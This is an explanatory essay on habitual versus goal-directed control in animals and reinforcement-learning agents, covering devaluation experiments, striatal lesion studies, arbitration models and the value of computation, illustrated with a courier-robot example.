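# Habits and goal-directed control in the brain as a guide to artificial agents that combine learned policies with planning

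## How habits are told apart from goal-directed actions, in animals and in agents

Animals, including people, control their learned behaviour in at least two ways. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, and it continues for a time after its outcome loses value. An animal chooses a goal-directed action because of the outcome it expects and what that outcome is worth now. On the day after an office moves, a commuter who sets off along the usual road is acting out of habit, while one who recalls the new address and picks a road to it is acting toward a goal. Psychologists have studied the difference mostly in rats that press levers for food, and neuroscientists have tied the two kinds of control to neighbouring parts of the brain.

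Many artificial agents divide control in a similar way. A neural network trained in advance chooses an action almost immediately, while a slower planning procedure works out what various actions would lead to. Psychologists ask what happens to an animal's learned behaviour when its objective changes, and the same question applies to these agents. The network may keep choosing the same actions even where planning would find better ones. Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain combines its two kinds of control, but each of their accounts resembles some agent design and so can be used to make predictions. Testing any of these accounts requires a way to tell habits from goal-directed actions, which ordinary observation does not provide.

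### The outcome devaluation experiment

Two different mechanisms could make a hungry rat press a lever for food. The rat may know that pressing the lever brings pellets, and want pellets. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, with no information about pellets in the link. Both mechanisms produce the same behavior as long as the pellets stay good to eat, so watching the rat won't show which one is responsible.

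Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished habits from goal-directed actions by changing the food's value after training. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one type of food, and also received a second type regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in another.

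The experimenters then gave every rat an aversion to one of the foods. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method. The rats ate sucrose pellets, an injection of lithium chloride then made them ill, and they ate less and less over several such pairings. The experimental group was given an aversion to the food earned by pressing the lever, and the control group to the free food. When the rats had access to the lever again, pressing it delivered nothing, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

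The argument depends largely on the choice of control group. Both groups had been ill, had learned to dislike a food, and had the same history with the lever. Later tests, in which the rats could again earn food, confirmed that the two aversions were similarly strong. The remaining difference that could explain the gap in pressing was whether the disliked food was the one the lever had delivered. The rats must therefore have stored something about which food followed the press.

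The test has to run without reward, which psychologists call testing in extinction, because a rewarded test would let the animal learn during it. Suppose a rat has only the link between lever and movement. If pressing still delivered pellets, the rat would press, get a food it now finds disgusting, and the link would weaken. It would then press less, as a goal-directed rat would, but for a different reason. Without pellets, the link can't weaken in this way. Pressing also declines because no food arrives, but that happens in both groups and can't explain a difference between them.

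An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how a rewarded test can hide a difference between two actions. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sugar session, which gave them an aversion to the sugar. The other half received it six hours later, too late to create an aversion. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the other rats but performed the first action just as much. In a later session, the actions again produced sugar. Both groups began at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both actions. The rewarded session alone would have suggested that the two actions were equally sensitive to the value of the sugar.

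A second experiment suggests that the first action was not a habit. This time all the rats became ill after the sugar, but only half tasted it again before the unrewarded test, and those rats performed the first action less. Apparently the others knew that the action led to sugar but had not yet discovered that they disliked it. Balleine and colleagues call this discovery incentive learning. How generally animals need it is disputed. Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less for a devalued food even without tasting it again, but Balleine and colleagues attributed this result to how close the action was to the food in his apparatus. Either way, an animal that persists after devaluation may know what its action leads to but lack a current value for that outcome. Similarly, researchers should check that a new objective has reached whatever part of an artificial agent does the evaluating before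 attributing the agent's persistence to stored behaviour.

### Overtraining and contingency degradation

Adams and Dickinson's rats were goal-directed by this test. In 1982, Christopher Adams reported that rats given much more training could keep pressing for a food they would no longer eat. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe this contrast between moderate and extensive training as the basis for defining habit in animal research, although their own five attempts to reproduce it in people failed.

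A recent version in mice shows the contrast clearly. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. In the main phase a press paid off only after an unpredictable interval, averaging 30 seconds. One group had two days of this and the other had seven. Before each test a mouse could drink its fill of one flavour for 45 minutes, either the flavour it had worked for or the alternative, and then had ten minutes with an unrewarded lever. Filling up on the alternative flavour controls for the general effect of a full stomach. The researchers summarised each mouse's behaviour with an index:

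devaluation index = presses when devalued ÷ (presses when devalued + presses when valued)

The score is the number of presses on the devalued day divided by the total across both days, so a mouse that pressed 10 times on the devalued day and 30 times on the valued day would score 0.25. A mouse that ignores the change in value scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing for the devalued drink scores 0. Mice with two days of training pressed much less for the flavour they were full of, while mice with seven days showed no detectable difference between the devalued and valued days.

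Repetition alone does not guarantee a habit. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), rats learned a sequence of five different responses, then half of them trained twice a day while the rest trained once. After ten days, the researchers found no evidence that the extra training had produced a habit. The reward schedule also seems to matter. Schedules that base rewards on elapsed time are a standard way to produce habits. Under these schedules, extra lever presses earn little extra food, so the animal has less reason to connect its effort with the result.

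Devaluation changes the value of an outcome but not the effect of the action. In contingency degradation, the food keeps its value, but the experimenter weakens the link between action and food, for instance by delivering food whether or not the animal responds. Manusky and colleagues used a harsher variant, an omission test, in which the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and each press restarted the timer. Mice with little training pressed less. Overtrained mice kept pressing, earned fewer drinks as a result, and still pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day. Because the mice could experience the new rule throughout the hour-long session, the omission test measures how fast behaviour adjusts with experience. The devaluation test is a closer model of an agent whose operator announces a new objective, because it measures whether behaviour adjusts before any experience.

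### Two regions of the striatum

Behaviour that looks inflexible does not by itself show that habits have their own system, because it could also come from a single system that works less well after long practice. The strongest evidence for separate systems came from studies of damage to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The outer region of its upper part is called the dorsolateral striatum, and the inner region is called the dorsomedial striatum.

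In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral striatum in some rats, gave others sham surgery, and trained all of them to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules that favour habits. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the sucrose by pairing it with lithium chloride. Rats with and without the damage reduced their sucrose intake to a similar degree, so the damage had not blunted the aversion. When tested without reward, the sham-operated rats with the aversion kept pressing, while those with dorsolateral damage pressed less. In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues added a group with dorsomedial damage, and again only the rats with dorsolateral damage responded less after devaluation.

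Yin and colleagues reported the complementary result a year later in *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005). They trained rats on two levers that earned different foods, an arrangement in which intact rats normally track which lever leads to which food. Damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum before training abolished the rats' sensitivity to both outcome devaluation and contingency degradation.

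Together, the two studies show a double dissociation, in which damage to one region removes habits but leaves goal-directed control, and damage to the other does the opposite. A single system that only got worse with damage would not produce this pattern, since it is hard to see how destroying tissue could restore its flexibility. In 2025, *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reported that inflammation in the posterior dorsomedial striatum kept rats from forming habits under a schedule that normally produces them. The region still appears to govern goal-directed control, but disturbing it can strengthen that control as well as remove it.

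Because the rats' dorsolateral lesions were made before training, we can't tell whether the rats never formed a habit or formed one they could not express. Manusky and colleagues instead silenced the dorsolateral striatum only during testing, using a drug that acts on genetically modified neurons. Overtrained mice with the region silenced pressed less for the devalued drink, but overtrained controls did not. Some control mice also contributed to the overtraining result above, so the two findings are not fully independent. This result implies that after seven days of practice the mice still knew what the lever brought, but that this knowledge had stopped governing their behaviour. The same may be true of a trained agent that persists in an old course.

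### The same distinction in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, has terms that fit these experiments well. The **state** is the agent's current situation, such as its position in a maze. A **policy** is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The **reward** is a number the agent receives after acting, and it defines the objective. The **value** of an action is the total reward the agent can expect to follow from it, both immediately and later. A **model** is whatever lets the agent predict what an action will lead to.

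An agent can learn values without a model. After each action it nudges a stored number toward the reward it has just received. For a single choice with no later consequences the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a fraction that sets the size of the nudge. Choosing from such numbers, or from action tendencies that past reward has strengthened directly, is model-free control. The numbers are cached: stored from past learning, and used without recomputing consequences.

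Model-based control computes the value when the agent needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here P(o | s, a) is the probability that the action brings outcome o, and U(o) is the outcome's current worth. Outcome devaluation changes U, and contingency degradation changes P. A model-based agent stores the two separately and can revise either one. A cached value merges them into a single number, so a certain reward of 10 and a 50% chance of 20 both give a value of 10. An agent with only that number can't correct it just from learning that a particular outcome has lost its worth.

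Many neuroscientists identify habit with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes the usual mapping onto the brain, which places model-free control in a circuit that includes the dorsolateral striatum, and model-based control in prefrontal regions and the dorsomedial striatum. Equating the two pairs is a hypothesis, because psychologists define habit by what an animal does in a test, whereas "model-free" describes a computation inside the agent. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, treated the two contrasts as candidates for the same distinction, which later work might draw more precisely.

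### The courier example

For example, a delivery robot might start each trip at a junction where the left route earns 10 and the right route earns 6. It trains until it nearly always goes left, but it has tried the right route often enough to learn its value. The operator then announces that deliveries on the left now earn 0.

A robot that only plans uses its model to predict where each route leads, then looks up what a delivery there is worth. After the announcement, it replaces 10 with 0, compares 0 with 6, and goes right on the next trip. This happens only if the announcement reaches the robot's table of worths and its route model is correct.

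Another robot might use only cached values and always pick the route with the higher one. The announcement has no effect on this robot, because its cached values don't record what the left route delivers. The value of left falls only when the robot goes left and receives nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such trip multiplies that value by 0.9.

| Trip after the change | Cached value of left before the trip | Cached robot | Planning robot |
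|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | left, earns 0 | right, earns 6 |
| 2 | 9.0 | left, earns 0 | right, earns 6 |
| 3 | 8.1 | left, earns 0 | right, earns 6 |
| 4 | 7.3 | left, earns 0 | right, earns 6 |
| 5 | 6.6 | left, earns 0 | right, earns 6 |
| 6 | 5.9 | right, earns 6 | right, earns 6 |

After five unrewarded trips, the value is 10 × 0.9^5 = 5.9, just below 6, and the robot switches. By then it has missed 30 units of reward. With a learning rate of 0.01, the switch would take 51 trips. Only the first trip corresponds to the devaluation test, because the later trips involve new learning.

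The cached robot is a poor model of an overtrained rat in one respect. Its value for left stops rising at 10, so a thousand extra rewarded trips would not make it slower to switch. Reproducing the effect Adams found requires adding either a tendency that keeps growing with repetition or a gradual handover of control from planning to the cache. The planner's advantage takes little computation here only because there are two routes. With 20 junctions in a row there would be more than a million routes, while the cached robot would still need to compare only two numbers at each junction.

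Brains and many agents have both habitual and goal-directed control, and accounts differ on how the two interact. In the competition account, the habit system and the planner each propose an action, and an arbitration process decides how much control each gets. This account must explain how quickly control passes to the planner after the objective changes. In the cooperation account, planning trains the habit system, or the habit system directs planning toward promising actions. This account must explain whether that help remains useful when the habit system still reflects the old objective. In the hierarchy account, one kind of control sits above the other, with goals selecting whole habits or habits selecting goals. This account must explain which level registers the change in objective and what the levels below it then continue to do.

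## The competition account: two controllers and a judge of their reliability

The best argument for the competition account comes from the lesion studies. Rats keep pressing levers after damage to either the dorsolateral or the dorsomedial striatum, so each system can control behaviour alone, even at a stage of training when the other normally would. An intact animal has both systems, and when they favour different actions, an arbiter of some kind has to determine how much weight each gets.

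### Control by the less uncertain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain follows whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. They reasoned from the different mistakes the two systems make. A planner uses experience efficiently, because one discovery about what follows an action immediately changes the computed value of everything leading up to it. But looking ahead through many branching possibilities requires shortcuts, such as ignoring some branches. Daw and colleagues treated the resulting inaccuracy as noise that builds up with every step of the search. A cache avoids this noise because it only looks up a stored number, but it learns slowly, since a reward takes many trials to change the stored values of earlier actions.

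In the model, each system holds a probability distribution over the value of an action, and the arbiter compares the spread of the two:

Q(s, a) = the planner's mean estimate if its variance is smaller, and the cache's mean estimate otherwise

The variance here measures the system's uncertainty about an action's value, not the randomness of the rewards. If a system has learned that a lever delivers a reward on exactly half of all presses, it is certain of the lever's value, even though the outcome of each press is random.

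Both systems' value estimates start out equally uncertain. The planner's uncertainty falls faster at first because it extracts more information from each trial. With further training both variances shrink, but neither reaches zero, because the model gradually discounts old evidence to allow for changes in the world. A lever press is two steps from the food (the rat must still go to the food tray), so the planner has to search further to evaluate it, which adds noise. Eventually this noise leaves the planner's estimate less certain than the cache's, and control passes to the cache. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, devaluation then no longer reduced pressing, which matches what Adams found in overtrained rats.

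The same calculation predicts two exceptions. Going to the food tray is only one step from the food, so the planner should keep control of it. The planner should also keep control when a rat can perform two actions for two different foods, because each action then gets less practice, which reduces the slow-learning cache's reliability more than the planner's. Rats in the two-food arrangement do stay sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. The evidence about closeness to food is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues relied on, the effect was significant only when the normal rats were pooled with two groups that had brain lesions.

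On the standard view of incentive learning, the planner learns a devalued food's new value when the animal tastes it. Daw and colleagues used their model to suggest instead that tasting makes the planner more certain, and so more likely to control behaviour. Their account predicts that rats without a working habit system should not need to taste the food at all.

### Judging reliability from prediction errors

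A simpler way to estimate reliability is to keep track of how wrong each system has been lately. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, built an arbiter on this idea. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, later used it to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. The arbiter tracks a different kind of error for each system:

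reward prediction error = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

The cache uses the reward prediction error, which compares the cached value of the action just taken with the reward r plus the cached value of the next action. The planner uses the state prediction error, which is 1 − T, where T is the probability that the planner's model had assigned to the state s′ that followed. If T was 0.9, the error is 0.1.

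From the recent history of each error the arbiter computes an uncertainty for each system, and these uncertainties move control back and forth:

dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

P is the planner's share of control. The rate α moves control toward the planner and rises as the cache becomes less reliable, while β moves control toward the cache and rises as the planner becomes less reliable. If both rates hold steady, P settles at α/(α + β), so the planner ends up with two thirds of the control when α is twice β. The agent then acts on a weighted mixture:

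Q = P × Q(planner) + (1 − P) × Q(cache)

People in these experiments make two left-or-right choices in a row and arrive at a coin. In some stretches every coin counts, while in others only coins of one colour count, and that colour changes from trial to trial. A choice leads to its usual destination 90% of the time in some stretches and half the time in others. Planning works best when colour matters and the choices are dependable. Cached values work well when every coin counts and the destinations are random.

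Brain imaging by Lee and colleagues linked the arbiter to the inferior frontal gyrus, a region low on the side of the frontal lobe. Activity there tracked how reliable the two systems were. When planning dominated, this activity was negatively correlated with activity in the putamen, a part of the striatum involved in habits. Kim and colleagues found both patterns again. The negative correlation suggests that the arbiter works by suppressing habits, but it doesn't show that one region controls the other.

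Other imaging studies are consistent with this account. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) reported state prediction errors in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) found that weighing other people's advice against one's own experience engages a prefrontal area overlapping the one Lee and colleagues identified. The area may therefore weigh sources of information in general, including habits and plans.

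### Arbitration in compulsive disorders

If the brain has a separate arbiter, it should be able to fail while the two systems still work. Compulsive disorders are a natural test, because patients repeat actions they know to be harmful or pointless. Kim and colleagues scanned 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 30 healthy people during the coin task. The patients gave less control to planning. In the fitted model, this was due to greater uncertainty in the planner, while the uncertainty of their cached values was normal. The patients earned less than the healthy group in the stretches that favoured planning. Those with weaker coupling between the right inferior frontal gyrus and the putamen had more severe compulsions (r = −0.57).

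These results only partly implicate the arbiter. An arbiter in perfect order should also favour habits if the planner feeding it is unreliable.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, have better evidence of a fault in arbitration itself. They gave a version of the task to patients with alcohol use disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or depression, and tested whether a planning model or a cached-value model better explained each choice. When planning was the better strategy, the planning model better explained 51% of choices by the 19 patients with alcohol use disorder, compared with 58% for their matched controls. When using cached values was the better strategy, the planning model better explained 45% of the patients' choices and 34% of the controls'. The patients therefore adjusted less to what the task required. Weak planning alone should have lowered both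 of their figures.

The results are less clear-cut for the other groups. Patients with depression also relied less on cached values where those worked best, so this part of the pattern isn't specific to compulsion. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder switched between systems more than their controls did, but only where cached values worked best. Ruan and colleagues inferred the switches from two separately fitted models, and erratic choices could look like switching.

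### A blend or a contest

Under Daw, Niv and Dayan's rule, one system supplies the whole value, though they noted that a certainty-weighted average was also possible. Human data generally look more like an average. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the two kinds of control would affect choices differently, and found that both influenced people's choices. The signal in the ventral striatum also reflected both cached and model-based predictions, in the same proportions that best explained those choices, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only cached ones.

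A recent experiment shows habitual and goal-directed control competing. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people press one of four keys within 600 milliseconds of a target appearing. Over two days and 6,720 trials, half the blocks repeated a hidden 12-step sequence and the other half were random. People became about 10 milliseconds faster in the sequence blocks. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared, one with an 80% chance of earning a point and the other with a 20% chance, and people knew which locations were better. In the sequence blocks, either target could be the next step of the sequence, so the habitual response was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one.

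People picked the better target 85% of the time overall, more often when the habit agreed and less often when it conflicted. Wagner and colleagues modelled these choices by adding the two influences:

probability of the better key = σ(θ₁ΔQ + θ₂ΔR)

ΔQ is the difference in learned reward between the two keys. ΔR is the difference in how often each key had followed the previous two presses, so this habit term counts repetitions and does not depend on reward. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the strength of each influence, and σ turns the total into a probability. Models fitted better with the repetition term than without it. Substantial evidence showed that the habit's influence also changed when the habit conflicted with the goal for 30 of the 60 people, while the evidence favoured an unchanging influence for seven.

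A contest with one lasting winner can't explain these choices, because either the sequence or the rewards would then have had no effect. A new contest on every trial is harder to rule out, since alternating winners look like a blend when trials are averaged. Neither Wagner and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared their mixtures with such a model. The response times don't distinguish the two explanations either. Wagner and colleagues describe conflict choices as slower than choices in the random blocks, but the differences they report imply that conflict choices were about 3 milliseconds faster. Quick habitual presses on some trials and ordinary deliberate ones on others could also produce that difference.

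There may also be no arbiter. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, argue that the evidence for one is still limited and offer a model without one. In their model, preference for each action builds up until it crosses a threshold. Habits give some actions a head start, and goals determine how fast preference grows. Simulations reproduced the effect of overtraining on devaluation. Wagner and colleagues' data partly support the model. When habit and goal agreed, the habit acted as a head start, but when they conflicted, it mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the better key, which a head start alone would not do.

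Because the reward chances in Wagner and colleagues' experiment never changed, the experiment shows how people handle a conflict between a habit and a familiar goal, but not how they respond when the goal is new.

### Artificial agents with an arbiter

Engineers have built the competition account into agents fairly directly. In an early example, Fard and Trappenberg (2017), in *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, gave a simulated two-joint arm a learned policy, a planner and an arbiter to choose between them. The arbiter used the policy for the first two movements of each attempt, then kept using it unless the last reward prediction error exceeded a threshold. After about 300 attempts, the policy was supplying more than 80% of the movements, and the arm still reached moving targets almost as reliably as with planning alone. Both systems received the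 target's location as an input, so this doesn't test devaluation. When the arm had to reach for a target that was no longer visible, it stopped about 1 unit away on average with the arbiter, compared with 0.4 with planning alone. Fard and Trappenberg concluded that a better arbiter would suppress habits in such conditions.

Their arbiter did not take into account how good the planner's model was. The robot controller in *Curious Meta-Controller* (Hafez, Weber and colleagues, 2019) bases its choice on the model. It plans while its model of the world is improving and otherwise uses the learned policy. But a model that has become accurate stops improving, so this rule can switch to the policy just when planning would work best.

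*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* by Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) presents the design from that year that is closest to Lee and colleagues' arbiter. The design blends cached and planned values according to the two systems' reward and state prediction errors. In the simulations, four agents searched a grid for a radio transmitter. Agents that combined planning with learned reactions to radio cues learned fastest, but the comparisons did not isolate the arbiter's contribution, and the transmitter never moved.

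Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, applied the idea to a language model agent that acts out daily life in a simulated home. A habit controller retrieves actions from a memory of everyday habits, such as might follow a particular sight or event. A planner proposes actions for the current goal and scores what each would lead to. The arbiter then picks the action with the highest total:

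U(a) = w × (planned value) + (1 − w) × (habit strength)

The weight w depends on a fixed personal bias toward planning and falls when the agent is stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded. Prediction errors do not affect it. The agent is meant to look human and does so fairly well. In blind comparisons, people judged its written behaviour more human-like than real human behaviour 43% of the time. The main experiments used 30 everyday goals, such as preparing dinner, and did not replace a goal partway through.

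### The courier with a weighted mixture

The courier example shows what an arbiter does when the objective changes. After the announcement, the planner values the left route at 0 and the cache still values it at 10. Both value the right route at 6. If planning has weight w, the mixed value of left is

w × 0 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10(1 − w)

This is greater than 6 whenever w is below 0.4, so below that weight the robot keeps going left even though its planner has the correct answer. In Lee and colleagues' model, the planner's weight settles below 0.4 if β is more than one and a half times α. With a fixed weight and a learning rate of 0.1, the robot persists for the following number of trips:

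| Weight on planning | Mixed value of left on the first trip | Unrewarded trips before switching | Reward missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

An arbiter that tracks prediction errors can reduce the wasted trips from two to one. Suppose the weight on planning starts at 0.3. On the first trip the robot expects a reward of 10 and gets nothing, which is a large reward prediction error. The route led where the planner's model predicted, so there is no state prediction error. The arbiter therefore shifts weight toward planning. The cached value of left has also dropped to 9, so any weight above 0.33 now sends the robot right.

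But the arbiter can't prevent the first wasted trip, because it estimates reliability from past errors and the announcement produces none. Until the robot goes left and finds no reward, the cache appears as reliable as before. Daw and colleagues' version has the same limitation, because a known change in an outcome's value affects neither the cached value nor its variance until the agent tries the action again. One wasted trip hardly matters for a delivery robot, but a similar mistake could matter a great deal when an agent's next action is irreversible.

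Some changes never produce a prediction error. Suppose the left route still earns 10 and the operator announces that the right route now earns 20. The mixed value of the right route is 20w + 6(1 − w), which is less than 10 if w is below about 0.29. A robot with a weight below that goes left, expects 10 and receives 10. Its cache therefore looks reliable, and the robot will keep going left unless it explores.

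Bao and colleagues' rule could make the robot persist for a different reason. If left has a habit strength of 1 and right has none, and the right route has a planned value of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot goes left whenever w is below 0.625. Unrewarded trips don't help, because neither the habit strength nor the weight responds to reward prediction errors.

This limitation makes the competition account a better model of animals, since overtrained rats also keep working for a devalued food when tested without reward. In an artificial agent, long training on one stable objective gives the cache a good record, so the planner has little weight when the objective changes and planning is needed. If the objective changes often during training, the cache keeps making errors and the planner keeps its weight. People in the coin task likewise rely more on planning when the valuable colour keeps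 changing. An agent trained under varied objectives should therefore adapt to an announced change sooner than one trained equally long on a single objective.

An arbiter could also respond to disagreement between the two systems. Before the first trip, the planner already values left at 0, while the cache values it at 10. Wagner and colleagues' best-fitting model uses a similar signal, adjusting the habit's influence when habit and goal favour different keys. But the arbiter can detect the disagreement only if the planner runs even while the habit is in control, which gives up much of the time and effort that habits save. The arbiter would also need some reason to favour the planner's value, because the same disagreement would arise if the objective had not changed and the planner's model were wrong.

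## When planning is worth its cost

Habits save time only if the agent can decide whether to plan without doing the planning first. Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about and for how long. Its basic rule is to think only when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and computation required. The rule is hard to apply because the agent must estimate the improvement in advance.

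### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this rule its standard form in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states their definition roughly as follows:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of the thinking

Both terms cover the computation being considered and the best sequence of computations to run after it. The agent keeps running the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, and then it acts.

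In the courier example, the cached values are 10 for the left route and 6 for the right. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability p that deliveries on the left have become worthless, and planning would settle the question at a cost of c. Without planning it goes left and expects 10(1 − p). With planning it goes left if that route still pays and right if it doesn't, so it expects 10(1 − p) + 6p − c. The difference is

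value of planning = 6p − c

Planning helps only when it changes the robot's choice, in which case the robot gains 6. If c is 0.3, the robot should plan only when p is above 0.05. If p is 0.02, the average gain from planning is 0.12, which is less than c, so a rational robot skips it. If the left route has become worthless, this robot still drives there and loses 6. A robot can therefore persist in an action because it made a sound decision not to think about a change that seemed unlikely.

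The threshold for planning depends on how much a wrong trip loses and how far ahead the robot counts the benefit. If a wrong trip lost 600 instead of 6, the robot should plan whenever p exceeded 0.0005. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the right route now earns 20, while the left still earns 10. Planning would gain an average of 0.1 on the next trip, less than the 0.3 it uses up, so a robot that weighs each trip separately would never plan. But the robot could use the answer on every later trip. With 100 trips left, planning once would gain an average of 10, or 9.7 after subtracting the 0.3.

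### Why one-step estimates stop too early

Applying the definition exactly means considering every computation that might follow the next one. A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this shortcut in a program that played Othello. The program soundly beat a conventional search that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. But they also showed that the shortcut is not valid in general.

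The one-step estimate fails when changing a decision takes more than one computation. Suppose the courier robot has a third route that earns 12 if two bridges are both open, and nothing otherwise. Each bridge is independently open with probability 0.8, and checking one costs 0.1. Without any checks, the route is worth 12 × 0.64 = 7.68 on average, so the robot prefers the left route at 10. Finding one bridge open raises the estimate only to 9.6, so no single check can change the choice, and the one-step estimate of a check's value is −0.1. But if the robot checks the second bridge whenever the first is open, it finds both open 64% of the time and earns 12 instead of 10. The average gain is 1.28 and the average cost is 0.18, so the true value of checking is 1.1.

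Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treated the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem of its own. The state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent either pays c for another computation or stops and takes the action that now looks best. Starting from state s, a rule for thinking has the value

V(s) = E[max μᵢ − cN]

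where N is the number of computations before the agent stops, μᵢ is the expected value of action i given their results, and the maximum is over the available actions. The best rule maximises V. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best rule does as well. The one-step rule can therefore stop too early, but it never continues when the best rule would stop. In an agent whose starting beliefs come from a cache, this error favours the cached action.

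They also proved that the best rule's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If the courier's p is 0.1, perfect information is worth 0.6, so at a cost of 0.01 per simulated trip, the courier should run at most 60 on average. A single decision can take more. If the evidence stays evenly balanced, the choice is as open as it was at the start and the cost of past computations can't be recovered, so an optimal agent may continue even after that cost exceeds what the decision was worth.

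*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* notes that choosing the right deliberation may itself take a very large amount of computation. Practical agents therefore use rules for deliberation that were designed beforehand or learned. A learned rule is cached, so it can go out of date when the objective changes, just as a cached action can.

### Habit as a way of saving time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, used the value of computation to explain why animals shift from planning to habit. In their model, the planner always gives correct values but takes time. The habit system responds at once, but its estimate of each action's value is uncertain and is represented as a probability distribution.

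Before acting, the agent uses these distributions to work out how much it would gain from knowing an action's true value. The knowledge would be useful if the action that looks best turned out to be worse than the runner-up, or if another action turned out to be better than the apparent best. The average gain over all the possibilities is the value of perfect information, or VPI. The agent plans when

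VPI(a) > R × τ

where R is the average reward it has recently earned per unit of time and τ is the time that planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward the agent gives up by pausing. A courier that earns 0.1 per second and takes three seconds to plan would pay the 0.3 assumed above.

Early in training the distributions are wide and overlap, so learning the true values could easily change the choice. With practice they separate, and the VPI falls below the reward lost by pausing. Keramati and colleagues simulated rats that pressed a lever for food. After 40 training trials the simulated rats still planned, and they cut back on pressing as soon as the food was devalued. Their planning time dropped to zero after almost 100 trials. Rats trained for 240 trials kept pressing at first after devaluation, as Adams's overtrained rats did. The planner in this model is as accurate as ever, but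 planning no longer improves the choice enough to justify the delay. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, habits take over because the planner ends up less certain than the cache.

The two accounts also differ on why rats keep planning when they choose between two foods. Daw and colleagues suggested that they do so because each action gets less practice. Keramati and colleagues argue that the foods are worth about the same, so the distributions keep overlapping however long training lasts. They predict that rats would form a habit if one food were clearly better. By the same reasoning, a courier with routes worth 10 and 6 would stop planning, while one with routes worth 10 and 9.9 would continue. An agent of this kind would be slowest to adapt to a new objective in situations where one option had been clearly best under the old objective.

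In the simulated test without food, the rats' average reward gradually fell, so they gave up less reward by pausing and eventually began planning again. This effect would be weaker for an agent that still gets some reward from its old action. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that instructions that reach only the planner leave the VPI unchanged, so an announcement wouldn't help restart planning. The courier would need another source for its estimate of p, such as a standing rule that any message from the operator triggers planning.

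### Thinking time in rats and people

Some behaviour in rats fits this account. At a choice point in a maze, a rat often pauses and turns its head from one option to the other, but does this less after extensive training. Many researchers interpret the pauses as planning.

An old habit can persist after a rule changes, but a fraction of a second more to respond can be enough for people to override it. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a study in which Hardwick and colleagues taught people to press a different key for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people had to respond quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600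 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Because the experimenters set the time limits, the study doesn't show whether people choose sensibly when to think.

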